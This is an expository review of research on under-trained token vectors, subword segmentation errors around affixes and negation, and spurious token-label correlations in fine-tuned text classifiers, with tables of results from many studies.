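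Not all training code has this effect. Land and Bartolo found near-zero vectors in OLMo v1.7 but not in OLMo v1, which used no weight decay, or in GPT-NeoX, whose code applied weight decay only to the weights in use at each step. *Foundation Models for Discovery and Exploration in Chemical Space* (2025) also reports the effect in a chemistry model, for tokens that rarely or never occurred in its pre-training molecules.

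The vectors that a model uses to *predict* tokens behave differently. If $h$ is the vector for the context, $p_t$ the predicted probability of token $t$ and $y$ the correct token, the gradient for the output vector $w_t$ is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_t} = \big(p_t - \mathbf{1}[t=y]\big)\,h.$$

The bracket equals $p_t - 1$ for the correct token and $p_t$ for all others. A token that never occurs is never correct, so every update pushes its vector away from the current context. The pushes are tiny, but Han, Song and Park (2026) point out in *A Deafening Silence* that the usual optimiser, Adam, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. Small pushes in a consistent direction therefore become full-sized steps.

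Some models have separate tables for input and output vectors. Others, including BERT, have *tied* vectors, meaning one table serves both purposes. In a tied model, an absent token's input vector also changes whenever the model is trained to predict other tokens, so it doesn't necessarily shrink towards zero.

### Finding under-trained tokens from the weights

Land and Bartolo use these two patterns to find under-trained tokens without access to the training data. If the tables are separate, they rank tokens by the length, or *norm*, of the input vector and start with the shortest. If the vectors are tied, they take entries that almost certainly never occurred, such as reserved placeholders, and average their vectors into a reference $u$. They then rank every token by its cosine distance from that reference:

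$$C_t = 1 - \frac{w_t \cdot u}{\lVert w_t\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}.$$

A small distance means that the token's vector points the same way as those of tokens known to have had no training.

Neither ranking has a natural cut-off, so Land and Bartolo took the most suspicious 2% and tested them with repetitive prompts that make the model repeat an ordinary token with high probability. They counted a candidate as confirmed if the probability of repeating it stayed below 1%. For OLMo v1.7, they could also compare the rankings with how often each token occurred in training, and the two agreed closely from absent tokens to the most common. When they ran the prompts on all 49,575 testable tokens, they confirmed 191, compared with 175 from the top 2% alone.

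In most models, the confirmed tokens made up 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary, well below the 4% to 10% that Sun and colleagues classed as residues. Most residues are therefore probably rare rather than untrained.

#### The smallest norm as a warning sign

One bad token may be enough to spoil an input, so an average over all its tokens could hide the problem. Sawada and Goyal (2025), in *Train It and Forget It*, instead take the smallest norm in a sequence $L$:

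$$\min_{t \in L} \lVert E(t)\rVert,$$

where $E(t)$ is the token's vector. They changed the segmentation of 2,998 German sentences in five ways and had Qwen-2-7B translate them into English. In "sensitive" cases, a small change in segmentation had a large effect on the translation, while in "robust" cases a large change had little effect. The smallest norms were 1,540 to 1,627 in the sensitive groups and 2,720 to 2,891 in the robust ones.

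The gap is consistent with harm from under-trained tokens, but how Sawada and Goyal formed the groups could also explain part of it. They defined robust cases as those with the most re-cutting, which tends to replace long, rare tokens with short, common ones. That alone might give the robust cases higher norms.

In BERT, small norms appear to mark common words rather than undertrained ones. *On the Sentence Embeddings from Pre-trained Language Models* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2020) reports that the average norm of BERT's word vectors was 0.95 for the 100 most common words, 1.04 for the next 400, 1.22 for words up to rank 5,000 and 1.45 for the rarest group measured. A check that flags small norms would therefore flag words like *the*. BERT uses the same vectors for input and output, so the way training pushes output vectors is a plausible cause.

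Multilingual BERT may differ again. *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) reports that rare words in multilingual BERT lie near the origin and frequent words lie far from it, the reverse of English BERT. That comparison uses the vectors of words in context rather than the rows of the embedding table, so it doesn't show how the norms of those rows vary with word frequency. Anyone who wants to use norms on live inputs first needs to check whether rare tokens have larger or smaller norms in their own encoder.

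### Why untrained vectors become alike

Two tokens that never occur receive almost the same pushes, so their output vectors may end up almost the same. Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026), in *To See the Unseen*, prove a version of this for gradient descent with weight decay. If tokens $i$ and $j$ are both absent from the training data, then

$$\lVert w_j^{(s+1)} - w_i^{(s+1)}\rVert \le \big(1 - \lambda\eta + \eta r^2 p\big)\,\lVert w_j^{(s)} - w_i^{(s)}\rVert,$$

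where $s$ counts training steps, $r$ is the greatest possible length of the context vector and $p$ is the highest probability that the model gives to either token. Once the model has learned that these tokens don't occur, $p$ is close to zero. The factor in brackets then falls below 1, and the vectors move closer together at every step. The proof doesn't cover Adam-type optimisers, but in experiments with one of them Lazić and colleagues saw the same collapse, even without weight decay.

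They also measured it in Gemma 3, a family of generative models with tied vectors and 99 entries that its developers deliberately left unused. The table gives the average cosine similarity in the instruction-trained versions, both among those entries and among 100 random ordinary tokens.

| Gemma 3 model | Unused entries | Ordinary tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 1B | 0.78 | 0.09 |
| 4B | 0.33 | 0.03 |
| 12B | 0.23 | 0.02 |
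| 27B | 0.24 | 0.01 |

The collapse is severe only in the smallest model, which is still larger than most encoders. If it also happens in encoders, a classifier would represent two words with different under-trained fragments in much the same way.

The similarity may also slow later learning. Lazić and colleagues fine-tuned the 1B model on logic puzzles in which single tokens served as variable names. Accuracy reached about 90% within 500 steps when the names were adjectives or letters, but took about 5,000 steps when they were unused entries. The adjectives and letters were also already familiar to the model, so the similarity may not explain the whole difference.

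A further experiment better separates the effect of untrained vectors from the effect of vectors that are hard to tell apart. Small models trained from scratch failed on puzzles in which every variable was an unseen token. When Lazić and colleagues froze all the token vectors at their random starting values, the models could solve such puzzles. The unseen tokens' vectors were still untrained, but they were easy to tell apart.

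Reserved entries are an extreme case because they never occur in ordinary text. The evidence for merely rare tokens is weaker. In Gemma 3 1B, some pairs of vectors for HTML tags and non-Latin symbols became more alike during instruction tuning, and one pair's cosine similarity rose from −0.04 to 0.27. Lazić and colleagues think these tokens were probably rare in the tuning data, but they couldn't check, and they doubt the change did much harm.

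### What fine-tuning does to an absent token

A classifier predicts labels instead of tokens, so the output pushes described above disappear in fine-tuning. The vector of a token that is absent from the labelled data gets no gradient. Only weight decay can change it, and fine-tuning is too short for that to matter. With a learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$, a decay of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the vector keeps its direction and 99.8% of its length.

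Fine-tuning a generative model is different, because the model still predicts tokens. Han and colleagues trained such models on new material and measured how much of the old material they forgot. In five settings, freezing the output vectors with the smallest gradients, mostly those of tokens rare in the new text, prevented 31% to 51% of the forgetting. Freezing the corresponding input vectors made almost no difference. The same drift could affect a classifier if its developers first continued BERT's pre-training on their own text, because BERT also predicts tokens at that stage and uses the same table for input and output vectors.

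*What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi et al., 2020) reports that fine-tuning mainly changes BERT's top layers and affects sentences from outside the fine-tuning domain less. *DeformAr* (2025), a study of models that find names in text, compared token representations before and after fine-tuning. In Arabic, the least affected tokens included some that occurred only in the test data.

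A well-trained token that isn't updated during fine-tuning often causes no harm. If the labelled reviews contain *excellent* but never *superb*, the two vectors are probably close enough after pre-training for the fine-tuned layers to treat them alike. An under-trained token has no such useful neighbours, and neither pre-training nor fine-tuning has adjusted the layers to handle it, so its effect on the label is largely random.

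Fine-tuning can repair an under-trained vector if the labelled data contain the token. In the chemistry model, fine-tuning on compounds that contain metals substantially changed the vectors of the metals' tokens, which had received little pre-training. Fine-tuning provides far less training on a misspelling that occurs once in 67,000 labelled sentences.

### The evidence from encoders

No published study appears to have counted the under-trained tokens in BERT, RoBERTa or a similar encoder and then measured how often these tokens change a classifier's label, though two studies come close.

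In *Pre-Training a Language Model Without Human Language*, Chiang and Lee (2020) pre-trained RoBERTa-sized encoders on artificial sequences of tokens in nested pairs, like brackets. The vector table had about 29,000 entries, but some versions of the data used only 5,000, 500 or 50 of them. Chiang and Lee then fine-tuned each encoder on the English tasks in GLUE, where most tokens had untrained vectors.

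| Tokens used in pre-training | GLUE average | Sentence similarity | Sentiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
| 500 | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| 50 | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| 50, with trained vectors copied into the unused rows | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| No pre-training | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.83 |

The two 50-token rows have identical layers and differ only in their unused vectors. Replacing those vectors with copies of the 50 trained ones raised the average from 0.54 to 0.62, although many English words then started out with the same vector. Untrained vectors can therefore hurt an encoder's performance considerably, even after fine-tuning on GLUE.

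The sentiment scores barely changed, though. That task may benefit little from pre-training, since an encoder pre-trained on English reached only 0.88. The experiment also differs greatly from ordinary use, because nearly the whole vocabulary was untrained, while a misspelled review might contain one untrained token among fifty trained ones.

In *Sticking to the Mean*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested tokens in 40 models that turn sentences into vectors, many of them based on BERT, RoBERTa or T5. They inserted each candidate token eight times into one sentence of a pair and checked whether the pair's similarity moved towards the average similarity between the model's token vectors. They found 868 of these "sticky" tokens. In a T5-based model, inserting them cut the score on one search task from 28.6 to 13.7, while ordinary tokens left it at 28.5. In the BERT-based e5-base, the same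 comparison showed almost no effect (37.0 against 37.2).

Stickiness is a poor proxy for under-training, however. The list includes ordinary words such as *carpet* and *human* as well as reserved entries and foreign fragments. Chen and colleagues didn't count how often the tokens occurred in training. They also excluded any entry that changes when converted to text and back, which removed 6,823 of the 30,522 entries in BERT's vocabulary. The excluded entries probably include those that begin with `##`, which are the fragments that misspellings tend to produce.

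### When well-trained tokens fail

Most misspellings, like *cofee*, produce common tokens in an unfamiliar sequence. One of Sawada and Goyal's five schemes is a clean test of this case because it splits every word into single characters, which are among the most frequent tokens in any vocabulary and so should have well-trained vectors. When Qwen-2-7B continued scientific abstracts, splitting the prompts into characters cut a score for resemblance to human writing from 0.90 to 0.40. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions, which are closer to classification, fell much less, from 0.66 to 0.62 on one test and from 0.87 to 0.86 on another.

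An unfamiliar segmentation isn't always harmful. Another scheme took the longest matching vocabulary entry from left to right, as WordPiece does. It segmented every abstract differently, yet the writing score rose to 0.99 and the multiple-choice scores to 0.71 and 0.90. The model had not trained on these segmentations either, but they kept most words in large pieces.

Like token counts, vector-based rankings miss unfamiliar sequences of common tokens, and more training on rare tokens would not help with these sequences. A single word can also contain both an under-trained token and a misleading common one. In *asssembly*, `sembly` is a rare token with a poor vector, while `ass` is a common token with a well-trained vector and its own meaning. For a classifier that flags abusive comments, `ass` could be more damaging than `sembly`.

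## Prefixes, suffixes and accidental word pieces

A correctly spelled word can also produce a misleading token. A reviewer who calls a product *superbizarre* is probably complaining. But BERT's tokeniser chooses `superb` over `super` because it is the longer match, then tokenises the leftover letters *izarre*. The classifier receives a word of praise that the reviewer never used, and no token for *bizarre*.

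The example comes from *Superbizarre Is Not Superb*, in which Hofmann, Pierrehumbert and Schütze (2021) tested how BERT's segmentation affects words with prefixes and suffixes, together called *affixes*. Linguists call the smallest meaningful parts of a word *morphemes*. *Superbizarre* has two, the prefix *super* and the *stem* *bizarre*.

### Stored and computed meanings

Psychologists have proposed that people understand a word like this either by remembering its meaning as a whole or by working it out from the parts. Hofmann and colleagues argue that an encoder works similarly, computing a meaning from the tokens only when it has none stored. They illustrate this with verbs ending in *-ize*.

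| Word | BERT's tokens | Occurrences in English Wikipedia | Where the meaning comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| *realize* | `realize` | | the token's own vector |
| *finalize* | `final`, `##ize` | 2,540 | stored in the layers |
| *mobilize* | `mob`, `##ili`, `##ze` | 6,904 | stored in the layers |
| *tribalize* | `tribal`, `##ize` | 0 | computed from the tokens |
| *templatize* | `te`, `##mp`, `##lat`, `##ize` | 0 | computed from the tokens |

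*Mobilize* begins with `mob`, but this should do little harm, because the whole sequence appeared thousands of times in BERT's pre-training data and BERT could learn what it means. *Templatize* is harder because BERT has not learned a meaning for the whole word, and the pieces `te`, `##mp` and `##lat` don't indicate a connection to templates. If this account is right, bad splits should matter for rare words and hardly at all for common ones.

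### Cutting words at their affixes

To test this, Hofmann and colleagues collected words with affixes from Amazon reviews, scientific papers on ArXiv and Reddit posts. They labeled each word based on the texts in which it occurred. For Amazon, they ranked words by how often they appeared in reviews with four or five stars rather than one or two, then kept the top third as positive and the bottom third as negative. The classifier had to predict the label from the word alone.

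They compared ordinary BERT with DelBERT, the same model with a different segmentation. DelBERT splits a word into its stem and affixes, using only tokens already in BERT's vocabulary, and puts a hyphen between a prefix and the stem. The hyphen makes the stem start like a new word, so *superbizarre* becomes `super`, `-`, `bizarre`. They also trained one version on only the stems and another on only the affixes, with arbitrary vectors replacing the missing parts. The scores below are F1 scores on the test words, averaged over 20 training runs. F1 combines precision and recall and equals 1 for a perfect classifier.

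| | Amazon | ArXiv | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | negative, positive | physics, computer science | entertainment, discussion |
| Number of words | 239,727 | 97,410 | 85,362 |
| BERT with WordPiece | 0.624 | 0.700 | 0.664 |
| DelBERT | 0.639 | 0.723 | 0.701 |
| Stem only | 0.573 | 0.697 | 0.684 |
| Affixes only | 0.539 | 0.603 | 0.596 |

On Reddit, BERT did worse than the version that received only the stem, even though BERT received the whole word. Its tokeniser had often split the stem, which was the most useful part. On Amazon, the stem alone was much less useful, because an affix can reverse the sentiment: *un-* makes *amusing* negative but *biased* positive.

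DelBERT gained 2.3 points of accuracy on prefixed words and 1.3 on suffixed words. WordPiece broke the stem in about 90% of prefixed words and 50% of suffixed words. It splits words from left to right, so it often matches the whole stem before it reaches a suffix. After a prefix, the stem stays whole only if the vocabulary has a `##` entry for it, which it rarely does. In topic classification, DelBERT gained most on the prefixes that WordPiece handled worst. In sentiment classification, it gained most on prefixes that can change a word's polarity, such as *non-*, *anti-* and *mal-*.

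However, DelBERT changes more than where words are split. It also uses the stem's whole-word token, which is probably better trained than a `##` fragment, and restores letters lost in word formation, so *applausive* becomes `applause`, `##ive`. The experiment shows that a recognisable stem helps, but not how much of the gain comes from where the word is split.

### Lost meaning and added meaning

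Hofmann and colleagues also looked for words that DelBERT consistently got right and BERT consistently got wrong. The table gives the average probability of the correct label for four of the most extreme cases.

| Word | Correct label | WordPiece tokens | BERT | DelBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *overseasoned* | negative | `overseas`, `##oned` | 0.22 | 0.96 |
| *superannoying* | negative | `super`, `##ann`, `##oy`, `##ing` | 0.28 | 0.97 |
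| *applausive* | positive | `app`, `##laus`, `##ive` | 0.03 | 0.85 |
| *inkinetic* | physics | `ink`, `##ine`, `##tic` | 0.04 | 0.98 |

*Overseasoned* and *inkinetic* accidentally contain the words *overseas* and *ink*. The tokens of *applausive* have no obvious negative meaning, yet BERT gave the positive label a probability of only 0.03, so a classifier can go badly wrong even without a misleading token like `superb`. For *superbizarre*, the comparison can't show how much of the harm comes from gaining `superb` and how much from losing `bizarre`.

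Some evidence from generative models suggests that an accidental token adds a meaning of its own. *Pseudowords as probes* (Chen, Loca and colleagues, 2026) summarises work by Haslett in which models overrated the similarity of words that shared a token but no real word part. The models also missed real similarities that the tokens hid. They rated the French *entrons* as unlike *portons* and *sortons* because the tokeniser had merged its ending, the shared *-ons*, into `rons`.

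*Tokens, the oft-overlooked appetizer* (2024) describes the same problem in ChatGPT's explanation of *besperple*, an archaic English word that means something like *bespatter* and has the prefix *be-*. ChatGPT explained it as a prefix *bes*, meaning coverage, plus *perple*. The tokeniser had also cut the word after `bes`. One anecdote proves little, but a cut between `be` and `sperple` would have made the real prefix easier to find.

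Chen, Loca and colleagues tested whether models find meaning in word parts as people do. They gave five language models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, the task from an earlier experiment by Gatti and colleagues, in which 60 Italian speakers saw a real word and two invented ones and chose the invented word that seemed closer in meaning. The models agreed with individual people in 48.5% to 58.8% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. An older method, fastText, which represents a word by all its overlapping letter sequences instead of splitting it one way, agreed in 66.3%. However, the comparison favours fastText because Gatti and colleagues had used its similarity scores to select the words. Chen, Loca and colleagues suggest tokenisation and gaps in the training data as possible causes of the models' low agreement, but the experiment doesn't show which is responsible.

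### Why the average gap is small

The Amazon difference between 0.624 and 0.639 is roughly 15 more correct words per thousand. It is stable, since scores varied by only 0.001 to 0.002 between training runs, but it is tiny compared with the change from 0.22 to 0.96 for *overseasoned*. Hofmann and colleagues chose that example from the extreme end of nearly 250,000 words. The average also includes words that WordPiece splits well, and probably some for which an accidental token favours the right label.

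Word frequency partly explains why the gap is small. DelBERT was better on words that occurred up to 500 times. On more frequent words, BERT did equally well on ArXiv and Reddit and slightly better on Amazon. DelBERT's unfamiliar segmentation probably prevents it from using the meanings that BERT stored for frequent words under its usual segmentation. If WordPiece merely cut frequent words better, BERT should have caught up with DelBERT on Amazon but not passed it.

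Many of the words also have no clear label. A neutral word counts as negative if it happens to appear mostly in bad reviews. People who labelled 100 words from each dataset scored from 71% on Amazon to 78% on ArXiv. Hofmann and colleagues treat these scores as an upper limit. Better segmentation closed about a sixth of the gap between BERT and people on Amazon, and under a third on ArXiv. These fractions are rough, because a score of 71% on 100 words has a margin of error of about nine points.

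### Other encoders and newer tokenisers

In *Evaluating Subword Tokenization*, Batsuren, Vylomova and colleagues (2024) looked for the same effect in four encoders. They call a segmentation "alien" if at least two of its tokens don't correspond to meaningful parts of the word. Examples are RoBERTa's split of *jogging* into `j` and `ogging`, and ALBERT's split of *stepstones* into `steps` and `tones`. One of their tasks was to decide whether a definition fits a word absent from the fine-tuning data.

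| | ALBERT | BERT | RoBERTa | DeBERTaV3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words with alien segmentations | 28.5% | 35.2% | 31.9% | 14.3% |
| Accuracy, single-token words | 93.3% | 95.3% | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| Accuracy, meaningful pieces | 71.4% | 77.0% | 72.4% | 75.5% |
| Accuracy, alien pieces | 67.2% | 72.4% | 66.8% | 68.4% |

DeBERTaV3's much larger vocabulary produced fewer alien segmentations, but its accuracy on them was still seven points lower than on words split into meaningful pieces. However, the rows compare different words, and single-token words are also more common. In another task, judging whether two words were related in meaning, BERT scored 73.2% on pairs of single-token words and 77.0% on pairs with two alien segmentations. The choice of words can evidently matter more than how they are split. Hofmann and colleagues avoided this problem by splitting the same words in two ways.

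Newer generative models still split words into pieces that include accidental prefixes. *Space-Aware Subword Tokenisation and Complex Word Processing in Language Models* (Gow-Smith, 2025) reports that GPT-4 and Llama-3 split *unicycle* into `un`, `icycle` and *unequal* into `une`, `qual`. The thesis attributes many bad splits to vocabularies that have separate entries for the same piece at the start of a word and inside it, such as BERT's `beat` and `##beat`.

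Gow-Smith modified WordPiece so that a piece has the same vocabulary entry wherever it occurs in a word. For English, this raised a score for agreement with morpheme boundaries from 33.8 to 52.7. Gow-Smith then pre-trained encoders of four sizes with each tokeniser, using more text for the larger ones.

| Parameters | 6 million | 21 million | 98 million | 370 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single words, WordPiece | 65.7 | 66.2 | 67.3 | 68.6 |
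| Single words, modified | 66.9 | 67.6 | 68.4 | 69.5 |
| Paper titles, WordPiece | 19.5 | 31.2 | 50.4 | 55.0 |
| Paper titles, modified | 23.6 | 43.1 | 52.3 | 55.2 |
| GLUE, WordPiece | 54.7 | 67.7 | 77.9 | 83.1 |
| GLUE, modified | 56.2 | 69.8 | 78.0 | 83.7 |

On single words from Hofmann and colleagues' ArXiv and Reddit data, the gap stayed at about one point even in the largest encoder. On titles of scientific papers, which the encoders sorted into 20 subject areas, it shrank to 0.2 points. The same encoders did both tasks, so size alone doesn't explain the difference. A title usually contains other informative words, which a larger encoder may be better at using.

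In other languages, the benefit depends on how words are built. Gow-Smith collected long words from internet forums and had encoders predict which forum each came from. On the larger datasets, the modified tokeniser improved results by 3.2 points in German, 2.6 in Finnish and 0.9 in Turkish. The gain was 10.7 points on a smaller German dataset, but its test set had only 125 words. German stems often occur both at the start of compounds and inside them, and ordinary WordPiece gives them a different entry in each position. The most informative Turkish pieces almost always appeared in only one position.

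Two further studies suggest that morpheme boundaries matter less than these results might imply. *Preserving Morphemes* (2026) tested small Nepali models and found that splitting words at morphemes improved text prediction by about 1%. In the tasks that followed pre-training, the only lasting benefit was in recognising names absent from the training data. Simply splitting words into more pieces helped just as much with those names, although it lengthened the sequences and worsened text prediction. In Arabic, *Morphemes Without Borders* (2026) found that models whose tokens matched morphemes more closely were no better at deriving words. GPT-4 produced correct forms of invented words even though its tokens matched morphemes poorly. Producing a form differs from classifying a text, but the result shows that a large model can learn regular word formation from poorly aligned tokens.

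### Negative affixes

A broken affix should do the most damage when it reverses a word's meaning, as in *uninteresting* or *effortless*. In *Revisiting subword tokenization*, Truong, Otmakhova and colleagues (2024) tested such words with a lexicon of 2,089 negated words and their counterparts, such as *unintended* and *intended*. They counted a segmentation as correct if the negative affix was its own token. Even the best tokeniser, T5's, segmented only 75% of the words correctly. Typical errors included the tokens `ill` in *illogical* and `irre` in *irregular*.

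They also fine-tuned five smaller models on 80% of the lexicon to decide whether a word contains negation, and tested them on the rest.

| | Affix kept as a token | Accuracy, negated words | Accuracy, other words | Accuracy, all words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 51.6% | 94.0% | 95.9% | 94.9% |
| RoBERTa | 61.4% | 93.1% | 96.4% | 94.7% |
| ALBERT | 73.7% | 93.3% | 95.6% | 94.5% |
| GPT-2 | 61.4% | 92.8% | 94.9% | 93.8% |
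| XLNet | 70.7% | 95.0% | 91.5% | 93.2% |

BERT kept the affix intact least often and had the highest overall accuracy. An intact affix is clearly unnecessary for most of these words, but the models differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show that cutting words in the wrong place helps. Many of the words are ordinary dictionary words whose meanings the models could have stored. Fine-tuning can also teach a model that `ill` at the start of a word often signals negation.

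Truong and colleagues tested three larger models, GPT-4, LLaMA-2-13B and Flan-T5-xxl, by prompting them with instructions and two examples instead of fine-tuning them. When the researchers put a hyphen after the prefix, as in *un-intended*, the tokenisers kept far more affixes intact. Accuracy on negated words rose from 76.7% to 95.6% for LLaMA-2, from 85.5% to 94.8% for Flan-T5 and from 89.0% to 91.6% for GPT-4. The hyphen also draws attention to the affix, so better segmentation may not explain all of the improvement.

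Many of GPT-4's errors on the unhyphenated words had little to do with tokens. Of its 235 errors, 42% were on words such as *detach* or *downstairs*, which reverse an action or a direction but which many people wouldn't call negations. Another 11% came from mistakes in the lexicon, such as listing *uncle* as a negated word.

#### Invented words and false affixes

Models cannot rely on stored meanings for invented words. Truong and colleagues attached 40 negative and 40 other affixes to 11 such words, producing forms like *dis-roagly* and *auto-roagly*. The models recognised nearly all the forms without negation but missed many of the negated ones.

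| | Negative affix | Other affix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 43.4% | 100% |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 57.5% | 99.1% |
| Flan-T5-xxl | 62.7% | 96.4% |

The tokenisers had kept the negative affixes intact, so segmentation can't explain these errors. Most involved affixes such as *re-*, *para-* and *a-*, which are negative in some words but not in others. The lexicon lists them all as negative, but a reader would have no good reason to read *re-roagly* that way. The low scores therefore partly reflect doubtful labels. They also show that correct segmentation isn't always enough, because an affix's meaning can depend on the stem.

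The opposite error is to find negation where there is none. *Deserve* begins with *de*, but it doesn't mean the reverse of *serve*. Truong and colleagues collected 330 words without negation whose first or last T5 token looks like a negative affix. Flan-T5 was right on 95.8% of them. Most of its roughly 14 errors were on words with *uni-*, such as *unidirectional*, that the tokeniser had split after `un`. The model could usually combine the false affix with the other tokens to reach the right answer, which is good evidence that accidental prefixes don't routinely decide the label. However, this model has 11 billion parameters, about a hundred times as many as the base version of BERT, and Truong and colleagues didn't run this test on an encoder.

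### From negation to negative sentiment

A negative affix doesn't always express a negative opinion. *Fearless* is usually praise, and *incredible* often is. When Truong and colleagues asked the same three large models for the sentiment of single negated words, the models were almost always right on negative words but had trouble with positive and neutral ones. Flan-T5 and LLaMA-2 often called neutral words negative, while GPT-4 often called positive words neutral.

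The affixes caused little trouble in whole sentences from two sets of film reviews. The models' average accuracy on sentences with a negative affix was about the same as on other sentences in one set and higher in the other. Changes such as replacing *uninteresting* with *not interesting* lowered accuracy slightly. The affix was therefore a useful sentiment cue, at least as strong as *not*.

Accuracy was higher on negative sentences with such affixes than on positive ones, which Truong and colleagues take as a sign of a bias towards the negative label. They don't measure how much of this bias comes from the affixes. That would require the same comparison on sentences without negative affixes, because a model might favour the negative label there too. Review sentences also contain other opinion words, which can hide the effect of an affix.

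Tan and Blanco (2026), in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal*, fine-tuned BERT-large to answer questions about passages that contain negation. The model did poorly overall, but it found negation no harder when it was an affix (47.0%) than when it was a single word such as *not* (46.9%).

Tan and Blanco then pre-trained BERT further to predict whether the next sentence would contain negation. Training on affixal negation raised the overall score from 46.8% to 50.1%, while training on single-word negation raised it to 48.3%. The affixal training improved answers about single-word negation even more than those about affixes. BERT must therefore have learned something broader than how to read broken affixes, perhaps because the training set had 167 different affixal words and only 36 single-word cues.

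Better segmentation may also do little to reduce the sentiment bias. Truong and colleagues suggest that models confuse negation with negative sentiment because the two often occur together in the large amount of sentiment data the models have seen. If so, a tokeniser that splits *fearless* into `fear` and `less` would leave the learned link in place, and might even make it easier for a classifier to use.

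## Spellings that went with one label in the training data

Even a well-trained token can mislead a classifier if it appears mostly with one label in the labelled data. In the first section's example, the link between *dont* and complaints came from the way the data were collected. Such links can also arise by chance, especially for rare fragments.

### Seven out of eight

Suppose a training set contains 5,000 complaints and 5,000 positive product reviews. The fragment `##ram`, from *chraming* in the earlier toy example, occurs in eight of them.

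| | Complaints | Praise |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews with `##ram` | 7 | 1 |
| Reviews without `##ram` | 4,993 | 4,999 |

Complaints make up half of all reviews but seven in eight of those containing `##ram`. The odds ratio is about 7, well above the 2.86 that Ravuru and Srivastava reported for *never* and contradiction in MNLI. In a simple classifier that adds up evidence from word counts, `##ram` would raise the logit for "complaint" by $\ln 7 \approx 1.95$, or by $\ln(8/2) \approx 1.39$ if the classifier first adds one to each count, a common correction for small numbers. Even the smaller shift would change the prediction to "complaint" for a review where "praise" had led by 1.0, lowering the probability of "praise" from 0.73 to 0.40.

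Eight reviews are weak evidence, though. If `##ram` had nothing to do with the label, a split of 7 to 1 or 8 to 0 in either direction would occur with probability $18/256$, or 7%. Among 1,000 irrelevant fragments that each occur eight times, about 70 would look this informative. An irrelevant token that occurs 80 times would show an equally uneven split less than once in a billion cases. The risk for real fragments is probably higher than 7%, because one customer may make the same typing error in several complaints, so the eight reviews may be only three or four independent observations.

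Fine-tuning changes a neural classifier's parameters in proportion to the remaining error, not according to token counts like these. If *refund* and *broken* already identify the seven complaints, little error is left for `##ram` to reduce. The counts therefore show only which fragments could become spurious signals. To find out whether classifiers use such signals, researchers have added some on purpose.

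### Injected tokens

In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) inserted dates, country names or HTML tags into training texts from only one class. Real datasets can contain such patterns by accident, for example as leftover web markup. The researchers fine-tuned the models with LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small added matrices. The *rank* of these matrices determines how much they can learn.

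In one experiment, the injected texts each contained a single date. When every test text contained a date, a model trained with dates tied to class 0 assigned 24,686 of 25,000 test texts to class 0. The model trained without injections assigned 14,003 to that class. A model trained with dates tied to class 1 assigned 24,488 texts to class 1.

That dose is much stronger than anything a stray typo would produce, since the date was a perfect marker of the class. Mateos Salles and colleagues also tried a less consistent signal, in which only half of the texts were injected but the inserted items amounted to 10% of each text's tokens. They then compared accuracy on test texts with the same injections and on clean ones. A larger gap means that the model gained more from the injected items. These are the results on film reviews:

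| Model | Parameters | Gap at rank 1 | Gap at rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctic-embed-xs | 22 million | 20.1 points | 7.0 points |
| OpenELM | 270 million | 18.5 points | 1.7 points |
| Arctic-embed-l | 335 million | 11.6 points | 4.0 points |
| OpenELM | 3 billion | 8.6 points | 1.2 points |
| Llama 3 | 8 billion | 1.0 points | 0.9 points |

Larger models seem less dependent on the signal, but a model that already gets nearly every clean review right has little accuracy to gain. Even a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model had a gap of 12.3 points. The effect of rank depended on the number of injected items per text. With one item, a higher rank increased the gap.

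LoRA had frozen the token vectors, so these experiments show that a model can learn a strong link between a string and a label by changing only the layers above. The experiments don't show how often misspellings cause such links. The injected items were conspicuous, correctly spelled strings, and a tokeniser may well split a date into several tokens.

Mateos Salles and colleagues also propose a way to define spurious tokens, based on the uncertainty about the label $y$ that remains once a token $t$ is known:

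$$H(y \mid t) = -\sum_y P(y \mid t)\,\log_2 P(y \mid t).$$

With two equally common labels, an uninformative token leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the label, while `##ram` leaves 0.54. A token counts as spurious if it leaves far less uncertainty than other tokens do. In two of the clean datasets, most of the tokens measured left high uncertainty, but the measurements excluded tokens that occur in fewer than 50 texts, which are the most likely to have low values by chance.

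### Unrelated words that drift together

A learned link can also be visible inside the model. *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis* (2023) describes how fine-tuning changes which words a model represents similarly. The researchers selected Amazon reviews so that *book* went with positive labels and *movie* with negative ones, then fine-tuned RoBERTa on them. Before and after fine-tuning, they ran each vocabulary entry through the model on its own, averaged the last-layer output into a vector, and found the entries with the most similar vectors.

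Fine-tuning changed the nearest neighbours of *movie* in RoBERTa from words such as *film*, *music* and *picture* to words such as *baffled*, *flawed* and *disappointing*. The model now represented *movie* much like a word of criticism. Its accuracy was 95.7% on test reviews with the same bias as the training data, but only 53.3%, close to guessing, on a test set without the bias, where every review contained *book* or *movie*.

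The researchers measured this drift by giving the classifier a token's 100 nearest neighbours and calculating how far the average probability of one class had changed. This *spurious score* was 67.4 for *movie* after biased training and 0.09 after training on an unbiased sample. For *film*, which the biased sample had not tied to a label, it was 0.03 in both cases. The link did not spread from *movie* to *film*, even though these near-synonyms had been close neighbours. By the same logic, a classifier might learn to associate *dont* with complaints without doing the same for *don't*.

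The method also found links that nobody had planted. In a set of film reviews, *spielberg* moved from near similar-looking names and words, such as *spiegel* and *iceberg*, to near *exquisite* and *remarkable*. In a set of online comments, *Canada* moved from near the names of other countries to near *hypocrisy* and *stupid*. But the score is only a rough guide, since five or six of the ten highest-scoring tokens in each of three datasets were actually spurious.

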